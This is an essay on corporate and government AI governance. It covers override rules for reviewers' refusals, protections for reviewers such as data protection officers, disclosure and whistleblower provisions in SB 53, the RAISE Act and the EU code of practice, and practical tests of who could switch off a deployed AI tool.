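In November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. It suggests that a bank may give people "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no enforceable standards, so the 2011 text remains the better model for a charter, even though it no longer applies.

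### Who may overrule a refusal

The reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so someone other than the person who asked for the project should be able to overrule the reviewer. If the deputy secretary asked for the housing tool, the agency head should decide whether to do so.

Schuett and colleagues suggest letting a company's directors overrule an outside ethics board if they match the majority by which it refused. If the ethics board refuses by eight votes to two, 80 per cent of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. A close refusal would therefore be easier to overturn than a nearly unanimous one, which seems right if the ethics board's members had good information.

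A refusal should stand until the person overruling it has written and signed a one-page statement. The page should state what the reviewer objected to, what evidence the signer has seen, why the launch should go ahead and who will watch for the harm. The override should expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that the signer has to look at the results before renewing it.

Company lawyers may dislike this rule, because the page could show a court that the company knew about the danger. Executives may then try to settle the matter by phone, or press the reviewer to withdraw the refusal so that nobody has to overrule it. The reviewer should file each refusal the day they make it and record any later change of mind separately. The charter can limit the delay by requiring a decision within five working days.

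A contract can also oblige the company to obey an outside board, but Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability under that contract. If the penalty is $2 million and a launch is worth $10 million, the company can launch anyway and still gain $8 million. They think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, so its power depends mainly on whether executives follow the company's own rules.

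### Who appoints and removes the reviewer

A veto is of little use if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that even an external board may fail if others can disband it or overrule its decisions, and cite what happened to OpenAI's board in 2023.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a board member require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. A company should not be able to remove members because of what they decided. They also prefer that the board choose its own new members and not get its money directly from the company. Meta, for example, pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance, so it can't easily cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling.

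These protections make it harder to remove lazy or mistaken members, and a board that picks its own successors may keep choosing people who agree with it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful board would itself need oversight, but leave open how to provide it. Fixed terms partly address these problems. A single term of four or five years is safer than a shorter one that the chief executive can renew, because an officer who hopes for renewal has a reason to please the chief executive as the term nears its end.

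EU law already protects one kind of internal reviewer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the use of personal data and monitors compliance. The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing this work, or tell the officer how to do it. EU data protection authorities say blocking a promotion can count as a penalty. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

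The employer can still dismiss a data protection officer for an unrelated reason, such as theft. A dispute may therefore depend on the employer's real motive, which was also the difficulty with the three dismissals at OpenAI. Some countries give more protection. German law allows an employer to dismiss certain data protection officers only for a serious reason. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted this rule, as long as employers can still dismiss an officer who can no longer do the job properly.

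In 2023 the same court ruled in *X-FAB Dresden* that a data protection officer can't also hold a post in which they decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. A similar rule for AI would stop a chief information officer who chooses AI tools from also reviewing them as CAIO. The rule would be expensive for small agencies, which would need another person.

The GDPR protects the data protection officer but gives the officer no veto. Management may ignore the officer's advice, though data protection authorities recommend that it record why. A federal CAIO has sole power over waivers but no protection from an agency head who wants a more cooperative officer. A CAIO's charter could combine the GDPR's protections with the authority that bank validators had under the 2011 guidance.

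### Who hears about it outside

Telling outsiders about an override gives executives more reason to avoid one, even if the outsiders can't reverse it. The charter could require the company to notify its non-executive directors of every override within 48 hours. Because the notice is automatic, the CAIO doesn't have to decide whether to bypass the chief executive, and is less likely to seem disloyal.

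Stix and colleagues propose letting their overseeing board send a government agency test results and information about safeguards and rules on internal use. In the most serious cases, the agency could veto some decisions. The charter should also list what staff may share. Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the proposal, was among the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

Wider disclosure has drawbacks. A test report may show attackers how to misuse a model, and teams may speak less openly if they expect the public to read the minutes. A government agency may also want the model for its own purposes. An organisation could publish only the number of refusals and overrides, and give the details to a regulator or auditor who must keep them confidential. The state attorneys general made a similar compromise when they obtained regular access to OpenAI's leaders.

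A review board can also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think this is promising, because staff may trust an independent board more than another department. But they warn that a board without the right expertise could easily make matters worse, for example by failing to protect the whistleblower's identity.

### What the law asks of AI companies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI don't require companies to give an officer or board a veto. They mostly require companies to explain how they make decisions, and they offer uneven protection to employees who report a danger.

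California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their internal governance and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

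The company must follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Writing a veto into the framework would therefore give the veto some legal force. The company could remove the veto later, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Its lawyers may prefer to leave the veto out.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and report to their directors on it every quarter. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on the list of recipients, so SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect a conversation like the one at issue in the OpenAI dismissals. It also offers little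 protection to someone who reports an unfair scoring tool, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition would have given an internal reviewer a strong argument for refusing a release, but later amendments removed it. The final law is closer to California's. It requires developers to publish a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

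**The European Union.** The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest of the three to a rule on stopping, but the company makes the judgement itself and may leave it to the chief executive.

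The code requires companies to make a senior executive responsible for monitoring how they manage risk. It has a useful rule that this executive may not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Companies also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

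### Two boards with the same refusal rate

Once a board is working, its refusal rate is weak evidence of whether it stops risky projects. Suppose an insurer's review board and a retailer's each refuse four of the 200 projects they receive in a year, a refusal rate of 2 per cent.

At the insurer, teams dropped 20 risky ideas because they expected the board to refuse them. They submitted only four other risky ideas, and the board refused them all, so none of the 24 went ahead. At the retailer, nobody worried about the board, and teams submitted 24 risky projects. The board passed 20 and refused four, which was only 17 per cent of the projects it should have refused.

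The following records would help an assessor to tell the boards apart.

| Record | At the insurer | At the retailer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | 20, with dated notes of early talks with the board | None | Teams also drop ideas for lack of money |
| Redesigns | 35 projects changed after the board's questions | Three, all changes to wording | A team may add a flaw in order to remove it |
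| Overrides | None, and the four refused projects are still off | Two refused projects launched on a vice president's word | An override by phone leaves no record |
| Incidents after approval | None | One, with two more complaints under review | Harm can take years to appear |

The retailer's board refused four of the company's 24 risky projects, but two of those are now running because of overrides. The company has therefore stopped only two of the 24, or 8 per cent.

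A year without incidents would not have shown that the retailer's board was screening projects well. If each of the 20 risky projects it approved has a 10 per cent chance of causing a visible incident within a year, there is a 12 per cent chance that none does. A quicker check is to have outside reviewers re-examine 30 of the retailer's 196 approved projects, chosen at random. If they can recognise risky projects, they should find about three, and the chance of finding none is about 3 per cent.

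The insurer's board needs a check too, because fear can also stop good ideas. The assessor can ask several teams to describe the projects they dropped, then show the descriptions to outside reviewers. If the reviewers would have approved most of them, the board is frightening people away from useful work. The insurer can collect this evidence only if staff record early conversations, including ten-minute ones that end with someone dropping the idea, and few organisations do this. Federal inventories seldom give a reason for a withdrawal, although UW Health at least separates tools that failed from tools it no longer needed.

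### Who could switch it off tomorrow

An assessor can test a power to refuse without waiting for a dispute, by choosing one AI system already in use and asking who could switch it off tomorrow. The assessor first identifies the person who has the technical means to do it, then finds out whose order to do so that person would obey, and then reads every document that gives someone the right to issue or cancel that order.

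Suppose the assessor chooses the housing tool in its fourth month, when the legal aid lawyers have begun to complain. The agency's charter now gives the CAIO a veto, and a system administrator in the IT office can disconnect the tool from the case files in ten minutes. The assessor then traces whose signatures are needed between the CAIO's veto and the disconnection.

| Document | Signed by | What the assessor finds |
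|---|---|---|
| AI charter | Deputy secretary | The CAIO may suspend a high-impact tool |
| IT operating procedure | Chief information officer | Administrators may disconnect a system only on its owner's order |
| System registration | Head of the programme office | The programme office is the owner |
| Risk acceptance | The previous head of the programme office | She has left, and her successor hasn't read it |
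| Vendor contract | Contracting officer | The agency may suspend the tool but must keep paying |
| Plan for working without the tool | Nobody | The plan is blank, and half the caseworkers have other duties |

The charter and the IT procedure conflict. If the CAIO emails the administrator, the administrator will probably follow the IT procedure, which she uses every day, and ask the programme office for permission. The deputy secretary could settle the matter but is travelling until Friday, and nobody else may sign. In practice, only the programme office, which wanted the tool, can switch it off tomorrow.

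The OCC's framework for examiners includes a similar test. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, people who monitor an AI system should have the authority and the "practical ability to intervene", and a bank may rehearse how it would suspend its more consequential systems. Stix and colleagues go further for advanced AI inside a company, proposing that software automatically lock out users who break the rules. That avoids waiting for someone's approval, but a false alarm in a benefits system could stop thousands of rent payments.

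The housing agency can fix the conflict in an afternoon by adding the CAIO to the IT procedure and naming someone who can sign for the deputy secretary. Filling in the blank plan will take longer, and until enough caseworkers can return, even a CAIO with a clear right to switch the tool off would hesitate to do so. In the meantime, the agency could prepare a smaller step, such as moving applicants with irregular earnings to the front of the manual queue while the tool keeps running for everyone else.
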